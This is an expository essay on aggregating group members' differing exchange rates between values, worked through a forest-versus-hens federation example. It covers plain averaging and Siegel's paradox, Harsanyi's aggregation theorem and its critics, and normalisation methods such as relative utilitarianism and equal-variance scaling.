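# How a group can set one exchange rate between values that its members trade off differently

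## What a group's exchange rate between values is

A group's exchange rate between two values is the amount of one value that the group must gain to accept losing one unit of the other. Groups need such a rate when they bargain as a single party, because their representative has to accept or refuse offers that bring more of one value and less of another. The members' own rates usually differ. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to get from these rates to a stance for the whole group, and they disagree about whether any single rate can represent that stance.

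Suppose a nature federation has three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe. It cares about forest, measured in hectares, and about freeing farm hens from cages, measured in thousands of hens. To give up one hectare of forest, Ana needs at least 1 thousand hens freed, Ben needs 4 thousand and Chloe needs 16 thousand. An egg company that also owns woodland offers to free 5 thousand hens if the federation drops its objection to clearing one hectare. Ana likes the offer a lot, Ben likes it a little, and Chloe would want more than three times as many hens. The federation sends one delegate to negotiate, and that delegate has to say yes or no for all three.

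Governments meet the same problem when they negotiate trade agreements, unions when they weigh pay against job security, and health services when one budget has to cover both longer lives and less pain. It also comes up when people with different moral views want to make a deal, and in proposals for AI systems to negotiate for whole communities. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes a vegetarian, Victoria, who starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty on condition that her friend Paul gives up meat. Both think this makes the world better. Victoria decides only for herself, but a society of vegetarians, some of whom cared a lot about poverty and some hardly at all, would have to agree on what Paul's diet was worth in donations before anyone could make him an offer. Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* imagines AI agents for 10,000 residents banding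 together to name one price at which they would accept a factory's extra pollution, though each resident would have a different price.

### What each member's number means

Economists call the number that each member gave a marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that exactly makes up for losing a small amount of another. Ben's is 4 thousand hens per hectare. He wants the deal at 4.1, doesn't want it at 3.9, and doesn't mind either way at 4. The same rate applies in reverse, so he would give up anything less than 4 thousand hens to gain a hectare.

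People rarely write down an exchange rate between values, but Ord sketches a case in which they would. Donors to opposed charities, such as those for and against gun control, could use a website to cancel their gifts against each other and send the money to a third charity that both sides like. Because donors may disagree about how effective the charities are, each would state a rate, for example that they would cancel each of their dollars against 0.8 dollars pledged to the other side. A federation that signed up would have to state a single rate, however many members it had.

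The simplest way to turn a rate into a rule for judging deals is a linear utility function. It gives each outcome a score:

utility = a × (hectares of forest) + b × (thousands of hens freed)

Losing a hectare subtracts *a* points, and gaining *x* thousand hens adds *bx* points. The two cancel when *x* = *a/b*, so the member's exchange rate is *a/b* thousand hens per hectare. Ben's *a* and *b* could be 4 and 1, 40 and 10, or 1 and 0.25. He would make the same choices with each pair because the ratio is the same.

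Chloe's rate is sixteen times Ana's. She may love forest sixteen times as much as Ana does, or she may love forest exactly as much and care one-sixteenth as much about hens. Both conclusions are interpersonal comparisons, which are claims that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss, and the three stated rates don't support any such comparison.

A linear function also assumes that the rate stays the same as the deal gets bigger. This is harmless for a hectare or two but can lead to a bad deal when the amounts are large. Suppose there are 1,000 hectares of forest and 4 million free hens, and that Ben's real utility is the logarithm of the forest plus the logarithm of the hens, so that each value matters more to him as it gets scarcer. His rate is then the number of hens divided by the number of hectares, which is 4 thousand hens per hectare, as before. The delegate,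 who knows only the number 4, sells 500 hectares for 2 million hens. Ben's rate has now risen to 12 thousand (6 million hens over 500 hectares), and he is worse off than at the start, because 500 times 6 million is less than 1,000 times 4 million. An exchange rate should therefore come with the size of deal it covers. The federation example assumes deals small enough that the rates 1, 4 and 16 hold throughout.

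Deals also carry risk. Suppose the company offers 6 thousand hens for a hectare, and the members all think there is a 40 percent chance that it clears the trees, goes bankrupt and frees no hens. The usual way to judge such a gamble is to calculate its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Ben is certain to lose 4 points with the hectare and gains 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points on average from the hens, so he refuses, although he would have taken 5 thousand hens without the risk. Ana, who loses only 1 point with the hectare, still accepts. In the strict sense, economists use "utility function" to mean a scoring that predicts a person's choices among gambles in this way, as well as among certain outcomes.

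### Why three people need one answer

Customers in a shop don't need to agree, even if their tastes differ. Each buys more of one thing and less of another until their own exchange rate matches the ratio of the prices. Ana, Ben and Chloe can't do that, because there is only one forest and one population of hens, and whatever the delegate signs applies to all three.

Krier describes a case between the shop and the federation. A developer wants to put up an ugly building, and the homeowners nearby pool their AI agents in a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The homeowners all have to look at the same building, but each gets a separate cheque. The federation has no equivalent of these cheques. Its members are compensated only in freed hens, and Chloe can't receive more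 of them than Ana.

The members could vote on a single offer from the company, but bargaining tends to produce a series of offers, counter-offers and packages, and the members can't meet for each one. So the delegate, who may be a person, a committee or an AI system, works under a mandate that defines which deals the delegate may accept without asking the members again. An exchange rate is about the shortest useful mandate. For example, "Accept anything above 4 thousand hens per hectare" covers every small deal in forest and hens that the company could offer.

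Such a short mandate leaves out how the members differ. In the federation's case, a delegate who has heard only "4" can't tell whether the members have different rates, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do, or all share Ben's. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses AI agents to model lawmakers' positions, makes a similar point about political parties, whose stated positions may represent only part of the diversity of views among their representatives.

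The Pareto condition is hard to dispute, at least while the members agree about the facts. It requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. (Ord uses the related term "Pareto optimal" differently, for an option between two traders that no other option beats on one trader's view without being worse on the other's.) All three members want to accept an offer of 17 thousand hens per hectare and refuse an offer of 900, so the delegate must do the same. The condition therefore rules out a group rate above 16 thousand hens per hectare or below 1 thousand. A delegate with a rate of 20 thousand would refuse the first offer, and one with a rate of 500 would accept the second.

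The Pareto condition doesn't help with offers between 1 and 16 thousand, such as the company's 5 thousand, because the members disagree about every offer in that range.

### Why "take the average" is not yet an answer

If the group sets one rate by averaging its members' three rates, the result depends on whether the members state them as hens per hectare or as hectares per thousand hens.

| | Thousand hens per hectare | Hectares per thousand hens |
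|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 0.25 |
| Chloe | 16 | 0.0625 |
| Plain average | 7 | 0.4375 |

An average of 0.4375 hectares per thousand hens is equivalent to 1 divided by 0.4375, or about 2.29 thousand hens per hectare. A delegate using that rate accepts the company's offer of 5 thousand hens, while a delegate using a rate of 7 thousand refuses it, even though the members, their opinions and the offer are the same in both cases.

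A change from hectares to acres, or from thousands of hens to single hens, does no such damage, because it multiplies every member's number and the average by the same factor. The damage comes from turning the rate upside down. If plain averaging gave the same result both ways up, the two averages would multiply to 1, and here they multiply to 3.06 (7 × 0.4375). For two members with rates r and s, the product of the averages is

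(r + s)² / 4rs = 1 + (r − s)² / 4rs

and this is greater than 1 whenever r and s differ. The same holds in a larger group. For n members, the product is 1/n² times the sum of r/s over every ordered pair of members, including each member paired with themselves. The self-pairs contribute 1 each. Any two different members contribute r/s + s/r, which is exactly 2 if their rates are equal and more than 2 if they are not. So the two averages agree only when all the members already agree.

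Currency traders know this as Siegel's paradox. Suppose that a year from now a euro will be worth either 1 dollar or 4 dollars, with equal chances. A trader who plans to change euros into dollars expects an average of 2.50 dollars per euro. A trader who plans to change dollars into euros expects an average of 0.625 euros per dollar (the average of 1 and 0.25), which is 1.60 dollars per euro. Mallahi-Karai and Safari (2018), in *Future Exchange Rates and Siegel's Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the difference between the arithmetic mean (the plain average) and the harmonic mean, which comes from averaging the inverted rates and inverting the result. They require any acceptable rule to give the inverse answer when all the rates are inverted, and they point out that this also rules out making money without risk by changing euros to dollars and back.

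The federation could lose hens this way. Suppose its delegate averages the members' rates in whichever unit an offer arrives in. The company first quotes in hectares, asking for a third of a hectare for each thousand hens it frees. The members' average is 0.4375 hectares, so the delegate agrees and gives up one hectare to free 3 thousand hens. The company then quotes in hens, offering to spare a similar hectare elsewhere if the federation releases it from an old promise to free 6 thousand. Averaged in hens, the members' rate is 7 thousand per hectare, so the delegate agrees again. The federation ends up with as much forest as before and 3 thousand fewer free hens.

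Fixing the unit permanently would stop the company's round trip, but it wouldn't give the members a shared reason to prefer one unit, and they would have good reason to disagree about the choice. In hens per hectare, Chloe's number affects the average most. If she doubled her demand to 32 thousand, the average would rise from 7 thousand to 12.3 thousand, whereas Ana could halve hers and lower it only to 6.8 thousand. In hectares per thousand hens, Ana's number matters most. If she halved her demand, the average, converted back into hens per hectare, would fall from 2.29 thousand to 1.30 thousand, while Chloe's doubling would raise it only to 2.34 thousand. Chloe will therefore want to count in hens and Ana in hectares.

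The two averages differ because they weight the members' utilities differently. Averaging hens per hectare amounts to setting b = 1 for everybody and adding up the three utility functions. The sum gives 21 points per hectare and 3 points per thousand hens, a rate of 7 thousand hens per hectare. This treats a freed hen as worth the same to Ana, Ben and Chloe. Averaging hectares per thousand hens amounts to setting a = 1 for everybody, which treats a hectare of forest as worth the same to all three. The sum then gives 3 points per hectare and 1.3125 points per thousand hens, a rate of 2.29 thousand hens per hectare. No member made either of these interpersonal comparisons, so whoever picks the unit has in effect picked the members' weights, the factors by which each utility counts in the sum.

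### Six views

Proposals for a better mandate come in six main kinds. The first adds up the members' utilities, using weights that someone has to choose and defend openly, and takes the group's rate from the total. The second rescales every member's utility function by a common rule before adding (normalisation), so that each member has equal say and nobody gains from the scale of their numbers. The third has members use up money or a limited number of votes to influence the rate, so that those who care most can move it furthest. The fourth leaves utilities alone and combines the members' stated rates with a rule that gives equivalent results whichever value is measured in units of the other, such as the median or the geometric mean, both of which are 4 here. The fifth gives the delegate a range of rates, with authority to settle the clear cases and instructions to refer the rest to the members.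 The sixth denies that there is any single rate, because no one imaginary chooser could represent Ana, Ben and Chloe together.

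## Adding up members' utilities: Harsanyi's theorem

A plain average gives the members weights that nobody chose. The federation could instead choose the weights openly, multiply each member's utility by that member's weight, and tell the delegate to pursue the largest total. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) gives the strongest argument for this in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. He proved that any group that handles risk consistently and respects its members' unanimous preferences must behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.

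### The premises

Harsanyi assumed that every member ranks prospects, which are certain outcomes or gambles, by expected utility. He assumed the same of the group, so the delegate acts on a single utility function for the whole group. He also applied the Pareto condition to gambles. The most useful version of that condition requires the group to be indifferent between two prospects if every member is, and to prefer one if some members prefer it and nobody prefers the other.

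Ranking prospects by expected utility amounts to satisfying four axioms, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out. Completeness requires the delegate to have a view on every pair of prospects. Transitivity means that a delegate who ranks offer A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Continuity means that, given the same ranking, a gamble between A and C beats B if the chance of C is small enough and loses to B if it is large enough. Independence means that adding the same chance of some third prospect to both A and B doesn't change which is better. For example, if a regulator has a 30 percent chance of blocking whichever deal the delegate signs, a delegate who preferred A to B without that risk should still prefer A.

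These are modest demands on someone who bargains for others. A delegate who broke transitivity could agree to each of a series of changes the company proposed and end up where they started. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes Harsanyi's later description of the theorem's philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial".

### The proof for two members

Leaving Ben aside for now, we can score deals so that Ana and Chloe each get 1 point per thousand hens. On this scale, Ana loses 1 point per hectare and Chloe loses 16. So the egg company's offer of 5 thousand hens for a hectare is worth +4 to Ana and −11 to Chloe. We want to find the group's score for the offer, where no deal scores 0. The steps adapt a proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk about two people who share out fruit.

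1. The offer splits into two smaller deals, each of which matters to only one member. Ana's part swaps 0.27 hectares for 4.27 thousand hens. This is 16 thousand hens per hectare, so Chloe doesn't mind either way, and Ana gains 4 points. Chloe's part swaps the other 0.73 hectares for the other 0.73 thousand hens. This is Ana's own rate, so she doesn't mind either way, and Chloe loses 11 points. (The exact fractions are 4/15 and 11/15 of a hectare.)
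2. Now compare two tosses of a fair coin. In one, heads brings the whole offer and tails brings no deal. In the other, heads brings Ana's part and tails brings Chloe's part. Ana expects to gain 2 points from either toss, and Chloe expects to lose 5.5 from either. Both members are indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too.
3. Because the group ranks gambles by expected utility, half its score for the whole offer equals half its score for Ana's part plus half its score for Chloe's part. The score for the whole offer is therefore the sum of the scores for the parts.
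4. Let α be the group's score for a deal that gains Ana 1 point and leaves Chloe indifferent. Both members are indifferent between that deal and a one-in-four chance of Ana's part, so Ana's part scores 4α. Let β be the group's score for a deal that gains Chloe 1 point and leaves Ana indifferent. A gamble with 11 chances in 12 of that deal and 1 chance in 12 of Chloe's part is worth nothing to either member. The group must score it 0, which means that Chloe's part scores −11β.

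The group's score for the company's offer is 4α − 11β, where α is Ana's weight and β is Chloe's. A different offer would change the 4 and the −11 but not the weights, so the group's score for any deal is α times Ana's points plus β times Chloe's points. The proof relies on a coin that both members consider fair, and the theorem fails when members disagree about probabilities.

The Pareto condition makes both weights positive, because it requires the group to prefer a deal that helps one member and harms nobody to no deal. Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever every member is, and d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, point out that weights can then be zero or negative. For instance, with a weight of −1 for Ana and 5 for Chloe, the group would demand 19.75 thousand hens for a hectare, more than either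 of them wants.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives this as the reason so many later writers published their own proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that he left an assumption unstated, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another. Step 1 uses a related assumption, since it needs some deals that matter only to Ana and others that matter only to Chloe. The theorem still holds without such deals, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same group.

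### What follows for the exchange rate

Give each member *i* the utility function *aᵢ* × (hectares) + *bᵢ* × (thousands of hens), and a weight *wᵢ*. Added together, the members lose Σ*wᵢaᵢ* weighted points with each hectare and gain Σ*wᵢbᵢ* with each thousand hens. The group's rate is therefore

R = Σ*wᵢaᵢ* / Σ*wᵢbᵢ*

Each member's own rate is *rᵢ* = *aᵢ/bᵢ*, so *aᵢ* = *rᵢbᵢ*, and the formula becomes

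R = Σ*sᵢrᵢ*, where *sᵢ* = *wᵢbᵢ* / Σ*wⱼbⱼ*

The shares *sᵢ* add up to 1, so the group's rate is an average of the members' rates. If everyone's weight is positive, it lies strictly between 1 and 16 thousand hens per hectare. Inverting the rate swaps the top and bottom of the fraction, so the same weights and scales give the same decisions in either unit, and the company can no longer profit by switching between hens and hectares.

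The weights can produce any rate in that range. In the table, each member's scale gives 1 point per thousand hens.

| Weights for Ana, Ben and Chloe | Group's rate (thousand hens per hectare) | Offer of 5 thousand hens |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 1 | 2.29 | Accept |
| 4, 5, 1 | 4 | Accept |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | Refuse |
| 1, 1, 18 | 14.65 | Refuse |

The members' preferences are the same in every row. Under Harsanyi's premises, the federation must choose some row of this table, or of a much longer one, but it has no reason to pick any particular row. With only two values at stake, the theorem doesn't even rule out any rate that the Pareto condition allows.

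Adding up utilities is more useful when there are three values. Suppose that Ana and Chloe also care about clean rivers. Ana would give up 1,000 freed hens for a hectare of forest and 16,000 for a kilometre of clean river, while Chloe would give up 16,000 for the forest and 1,000 for the river. Each of them would therefore give up to 17,000 hens for a hectare and a kilometre together. Now suppose the federation sets its two rates at separate meetings, choosing 14,000 hens per hectare, which is close to Chloe's view, and 14,000 per kilometre, which is close to Ana's. Each rate lies between the two members' own rates, but the delegate will now give up 20,000 hens for a hectare and a kilometre, which both members think is a bad deal. A delegate who uses one set of positive weights on members' utilities, whatever the value, can't make this mistake, because a package that every member dislikes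 always has a negative total. This is the best practical reason for a group that trades several values at once to add up utilities.

Adding utilities still doesn't show how much each member counted. Ana, Ben and Chloe care only about forest and hens, and any deal that leaves both Ana and Chloe indifferent changes neither, so no deal matters to Ben alone. Ben's utility function is 0.8 of Ana's plus 0.2 of Chloe's. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe therefore lead to the same decisions as weights of 1.8, 0 and 1.2, which ignore Ben, and weights of 2.6, −1 and 1.4, which count him negatively. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, construct a similar case and note that when members share only public goods, the weights are unique only if the members' preferences are diverse enough.

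### The Sen–Weymark objection

Even where the weights are unique, they are unique only for given utility scales. If Chloe's scale gave her ten times as many points for everything, dividing her weight by ten would leave every decision unchanged. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) uses this to build the weights into the utility functions, so that the weighted sum becomes a plain one. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scales, which is why both of the federation's plain averages could come from equal weights. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that several well-known ways of adding utilities, including Harsanyi's, differ only in their numeraire, the yardstick whose unit counts as equal for all members.

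The economist Amartya Sen therefore denied that the theorem was a proper foundation for utilitarianism. Mongin reports that Sen wanted weights that don't depend on the utility functions they multiply, and ideally equal ones. d'Aspremont and Mongin try to meet this demand by considering every set of expected-utility numbers that fits the members' preferences and requiring one rule to cover them all. They get equal weights by adding a condition called anonymity, under which the group doesn't care if members swap utility numbers. But a group that doesn't mind whether Ana gets +4 and Chloe −11 or the reverse must already believe that Ana's points and Chloe's measure the same thing, and someone still has to make that comparison. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise concludes that the theorem itself can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of a utility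 number has some meaning of its own.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that expected utility isn't well-being. The numbers in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and might be a distorted measure of how well their lives go. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with an example in which either two people have 5 units of well-being each, or one has 10 and the other has none. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the utilities add up to 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. Adding utilities therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, but a classical utilitarian, who adds up well-being, would be indifferent because both outcomes total 10 units.

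Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by imagining a classical utilitarian observer, who can measure each person's well-being and ranks risk-free outcomes by the total. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, an assumption that a follower of Harsanyi could hardly refuse. The theorem then applies to the observer, so a weighted sum of utilities must rank risk-free outcomes the same way as total well-being does. This is impossible if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. The observer is indifferent between giving two people 5 units of well-being each and giving all 10 to either one. A weighted sum of utilities ranks the two unequal outcomes level only if the weights are equal, and equal weights put the even split first. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that the conflict disappears only if each person's utility is a straight-line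 function of their well-being. Any group that satisfies the premises must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being. They concede that the group's weights may be unequal and call this a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory existed, words like "well-being" didn't refer to any one numerical scale, so there was no established quantity for the utility numbers to distort. She too accepts that the theorem leads at most to weighted utilitarianism.

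For the federation, the dispute over well-being matters less than the dispute over weights. To bargain, its delegate needs a consistent position on forest and hens, but doesn't need to know how happy either makes Ana. The exchange rate between them does depend on the weights, and neither defence of Harsanyi provides those.

### Comparing one member's gain with another's loss

If the weights should reflect how much each member stands to gain or lose, someone must be able to compare Ana's gain with Chloe's loss. Many economists have thought this impossible. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024). On this view the federation's weights are a political decision, like the number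 of votes each branch gets at a conference.

Others think the sceptics set too strict a standard. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) argues that the unreflective use of logical positivism, a philosophy that dismisses unverifiable claims, has done great harm to welfare economics. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng adopts Francis Edgeworth's idea of measuring happiness in the smallest increments that a person can notice. That would give a common unit only if every noticeable increment is worth the same in everybody's life. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that a more sensitive person would then gain more from the same improvement, such as a rise in income.

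Harsanyi took a middle position. Statisticians had shown that a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even without enough evidence to do so objectively. He argued that, in the same way, a rational and impartial group must act as if it compared its members' utilities. A delegate who turns down 5 thousand hens acts as if Chloe's loss outweighed the gains to Ana and Ben, whether or not the delegate thinks they can be measured.

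To explain how anyone could make such comparisons, Harsanyi had already proposed an impartial observer in 1953. The observer ranks outcomes while having an equal chance of becoming each member, with that member's tastes. Under the company's offer, the observer has an equal chance of being Ana and gaining 4 of Ana's points, being Ben and gaining 1 of Ben's, or being Chloe and losing 11 of Chloe's. The observer must share each member's preferences when imagining that member's life. This fixes the observer's utility function for each life except for its scale, which the observer must choose. If a thousand hens are worth the same in every life, the offer loses 2 points on average and the observer refuses it. If a hectare is worth the same in every life, the offer gains 1.19 points on average and the observer accepts it.

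Two careful observers could therefore give the federation opposite advice, and nobody could check either one's advice against real behaviour, since no one chooses between being Ana and being Chloe. Observers may also disagree about how to treat the risk. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know which member of society they would be should choose whatever is best for the worst-off.

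In his book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome held that the theorem makes sense only if comparisons between people are possible, but that we can use its conclusion to make them. As the philosopher Jake Nebel explains Broome's view, when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also judging that the first benefit is greater. If the federation decided after discussion that Ana's 4 points should count for less than Chloe's 11, it would also be judging that Ana's benefit was smaller.

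Nebel disagreed in 2022, arguing that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with him, because the quantities in the sum are contributions to the group's score. A courier might charge one euro per kilogram and one euro per 20 centimetres of length. The tariff trades mass against length, but it doesn't imply that a kilogram is as big as 20 centimetres. Likewise, the federation might double Chloe's weight because her branch pays twice the dues. Its decisions would then match those of a group that thought her losses were twice as large. Broome's reading works only for groups that already intend their weights to track the size of members' gains and losses.

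In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Lasse Mononen finds that an outsider could sometimes work out from a group's choices how it compares its members' utilities, but only if the group doesn't follow expected utility. Fairness gives some groups a reason not to follow it. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, one option benefits only one of two members, and another benefits only the other member by the same amount. Under expected utility, a group that is indifferent between the two options must also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss to choose between them, although the coin toss seems fairer because it gives both members a chance.

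Mononen studies groups that score each prospect with every set of weights in some range and keep the lowest total. In the extreme case, a group considers only its worst-off member. Suppose such a group consists of Ana and Chloe, and Ana starts out worse off. If Ana's position improves while Chloe's stays the same, the outcome rises in the group's ranking until Ana catches up with Chloe. The point where it stops rising shows which of Ana's positions the group treats as equal to Chloe's. A group that adds utilities has no such point, because its ranking keeps rising at the same pace. Mononen proves that the weights and the comparisons can be identified exactly when every shift of utility from one member to another changes the group's verdict in some situation. Groups that mix concern for the worst-off with the average meet this condition unless they ignore the worst-off.

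The result also requires that each member cares about some prospect that leaves all the others indifferent, so it doesn't cover Ana, Ben and Chloe while forest and hens are the only values at stake. And it can reveal only comparisons that a group already makes. A federation writing its first mandate has no past choices to analyse, so it has to choose the weights directly or use a common rule for rescaling everyone's utilities.

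## Rescaling members so that each has equal say

Normalisation lets a federation avoid setting its members' weights one at a time, which would mean telling Ana how much she counts compared with Chloe. The federation can agree on one rule for rescaling everyone's utilities before anyone knows whom it will favour, and then add the rescaled utilities with equal weights. Members gain nothing by inflating all their utilities, although they may still gain by misreporting how they trade the values off.

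### Worst option 0, best option 1

The best-known method assigns each member's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Adding these utilities across members is called relative utilitarianism, after Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Fleurbaey and Zuber note in *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) that Arrow had already credited the scaling to Abraham Kaplan in 1951.

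To use the recipe, the federation has to know the best and worst options. Suppose the talks with the egg company could save up to 10 hectares of forest and free up to 10 thousand hens, in any combination. Every member's worst option is to get neither, and their best is to get the full amount of both. If a thousand hens is worth 1 point to each member, the gap between best and worst is 20 points for Ana, 50 for Ben and 170 for Chloe. Dividing each member's utilities by their gap gives the following.

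| | Points per hectare | Points per thousand hens | Effect of 5 thousand hens for a hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | +0.200 |
| Ben | 0.0800 | 0.0200 | +0.020 |
| Chloe | 0.0941 | 0.0059 | −0.065 |
| Total | 0.2241 | 0.0759 | +0.155 |

The group's rate is 0.2241/0.0759, or 2.95 thousand hens per hectare, and the delegate accepts the company's offer.

The same sum can be read as giving each member a budget of one point to divide between the full 10 hectares of forest and the full 10 thousand hens. Ana splits hers evenly, Ben puts 80 percent on forest and Chloe 94 percent, and the group's split is the average of theirs. The recipe gives members equal say in the plainest sense, because their budgets are equal.

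### Why 0 and 1?

Dhillon and Mertens reached this rule by weakening the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining preferences can meet a short list of reasonable-looking demands. One of these demands, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens open by explaining why this demand must be dropped. If comparisons between people are to rest on their preferences alone, the strength of someone's preference for one option over another can be inferred only from how that person compares both with other options.

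Their weaker condition ignores only redundant options, those that every member finds exactly as good as some lottery over the rest. A deal to save 5 hectares is redundant if saving 10 and saving none are both on the list, since Ana, Ben and Chloe all find it exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. The other axioms are mild. Members' names must not matter, the group's ranking must respond in the right direction to members' preferences, and it must not change abruptly when preferences change slightly. Without the last axiom, the others would allow a member's weight to depend on how many others share their preferences, as Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*.

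Börgers and Choo derive the same rule from a planner's choices. Suppose a planner moves one percentage point of probability from Chloe's worst option to her best. The planner's rate of substitution between Chloe and Ana is the number of points the planner could move from Ana's best option to her worst in exchange and still be indifferent. Börgers and Choo prove that this rate must always be 1 if the planner's choices respect unanimous preferences and meet three conditions.

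- Separability: the rate between Ana and Chloe depends on their preferences only, and not on Ben's. This stops the planner from giving a member extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance: the rate doesn't change when members merely change their minds about a redundant option. This turns out to stop the planner from discounting members for having tastes the planner thinks are bad.
- Anonymity: the planner treats all members alike.

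They present this as a description of planners and decline to say how anyone should compare members. A group that wanted to protect minorities would have a good reason to reject separability, and their proof does not show that doing so would be wrong.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, make a moral claim. They start with choices that only two members care about and disagree on. If one wants a deal exactly as strongly as the other opposes it, they argue, the group should be indifferent. To measure how strongly a member feels about a deal, they find the change in the probability of getting that member's best option, rather than the worst, that would matter as much to the member as the deal. An offer of 2.58 thousand hens for a hectare is as good for Ana as a 7.9 percentage point rise in that probability and as bad for Chloe as a 7.9 point fall, so a federation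 of only those two would have a rate of 2.58 thousand hens per hectare.

Adding this axiom to Harsanyi's premises forces equal weights on the 0–1 scales. Mongin had claimed that no argument could establish equal weights from only one set of members' preferences, and Karni and Weymark show that theirs does. They acknowledge that their measure of strength is a normative judgment, and that their answer to the Sen–Weymark objection depends on it. The judgment treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. In support, they cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that any such postulate rests on ethical principle, not scientific proof.

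### Equal variance

Two members whose scales both run from 0 to 1 can still differ in how much they affect the total. Suppose a group has ten possible deals. One member scores one deal 1 and the other nine 0, while another scores five deals 1 and five 0. The ten deals make 45 pairs. The first member affects the gap between the two deals' totals in 9 of these pairs, and the second does so in 25.

Variance normalisation corrects for this by dividing each member's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. In the example the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. After rescaling, the gap between excellent and bad is 3.33 for the member with one favourite and 2 for the other. The member with one favourite has a preference in fewer pairs of options, 9 compared with 25, but has a larger gap in each. The squared gaps add up to 100 for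 both members (9 × 3.33² and 25 × 2²).

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give the main defence of variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They treat a group of people like one person torn between several moral theories, since both cases require comparing different scales. They argue against earlier rescaling methods and claim that equal variance most plausibly gives every person, or every theory, "equal say". They support this with two proofs that variance normalisation has desirable properties that all the other methods lack. They also show that different assumptions would lead to different normalisations, so a group that doesn't find their assumptions appealing has no reason to adopt their scale.

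To apply the method, the federation needs to know how likely the outcomes are as well as how extreme they can be. Suppose the forest saved is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10 hectares, the hens freed any number from 0 to 10 thousand, and the two are independent. The standard deviations are then 4.08 points for Ana, 11.90 for Ben and 46.28 for Chloe, and the group's rate is 2.64. This is closer to Ana's view than the 2.95 of the 0–1 scale. Ana cares equally about two things that vary independently, so a good result on one often goes with a bad result on the other, and her scores bunch in the middle. Her standard deviation is therefore small relative to her range, so the method gives her scores more relative weight than the 0–1 scale does.

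The rate of 2.64 assumes that forest saved and hens freed are independent, but in real bargaining, deals that save forest tend to free fewer hens. If the two had a correlation of −0.5, the rate would fall to 2.34. The 0–1 rate would stay at 2.95 as long as the best and worst outcomes remained possible. Members who disagree about the odds would also get different rates from the same rule.

### Options that nobody will choose

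Both recipes depend on what else the talks might produce. The next table keeps the forest at 10 hectares and varies only the largest number of hens the company could conceivably free.

| Hens that could be freed | Rate on 0–1 scales | Rate on equal-variance scales |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 2.95 | 2.64 |
| 40 thousand | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 thousand | 4.94 | 5.38 |

At 40 thousand, Ben values the full swing in hens and the full swing in forest equally. Ana puts 80 percent of her budget on hens and Chloe puts 80 percent of hers on forest, so they cancel out. At 100 thousand, the company's offer of 5 thousand hens for a hectare falls between the exchange rates that the two methods give, so the delegate accepts it on the 0–1 scales and refuses it on the equal-variance scales.

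Another awkward result is that the member who cares most about hens loses influence when more hens are possible. Ana cares more about hens relative to forest than Chloe does, so raising the possible number of hens stretches Ana's scale more. On the 0–1 recipe, her weight is 8.5 times Chloe's when 10 thousand hens are possible but only 2.4 times Chloe's when 100 thousand are. Whatever the amounts, both recipes in this example keep the rate between 2.29 and 7, the results of the two plain averages. That range is much narrower than the 1 to 16 that the Pareto condition allows, but not narrow enough to settle whether to accept an offer of 5.

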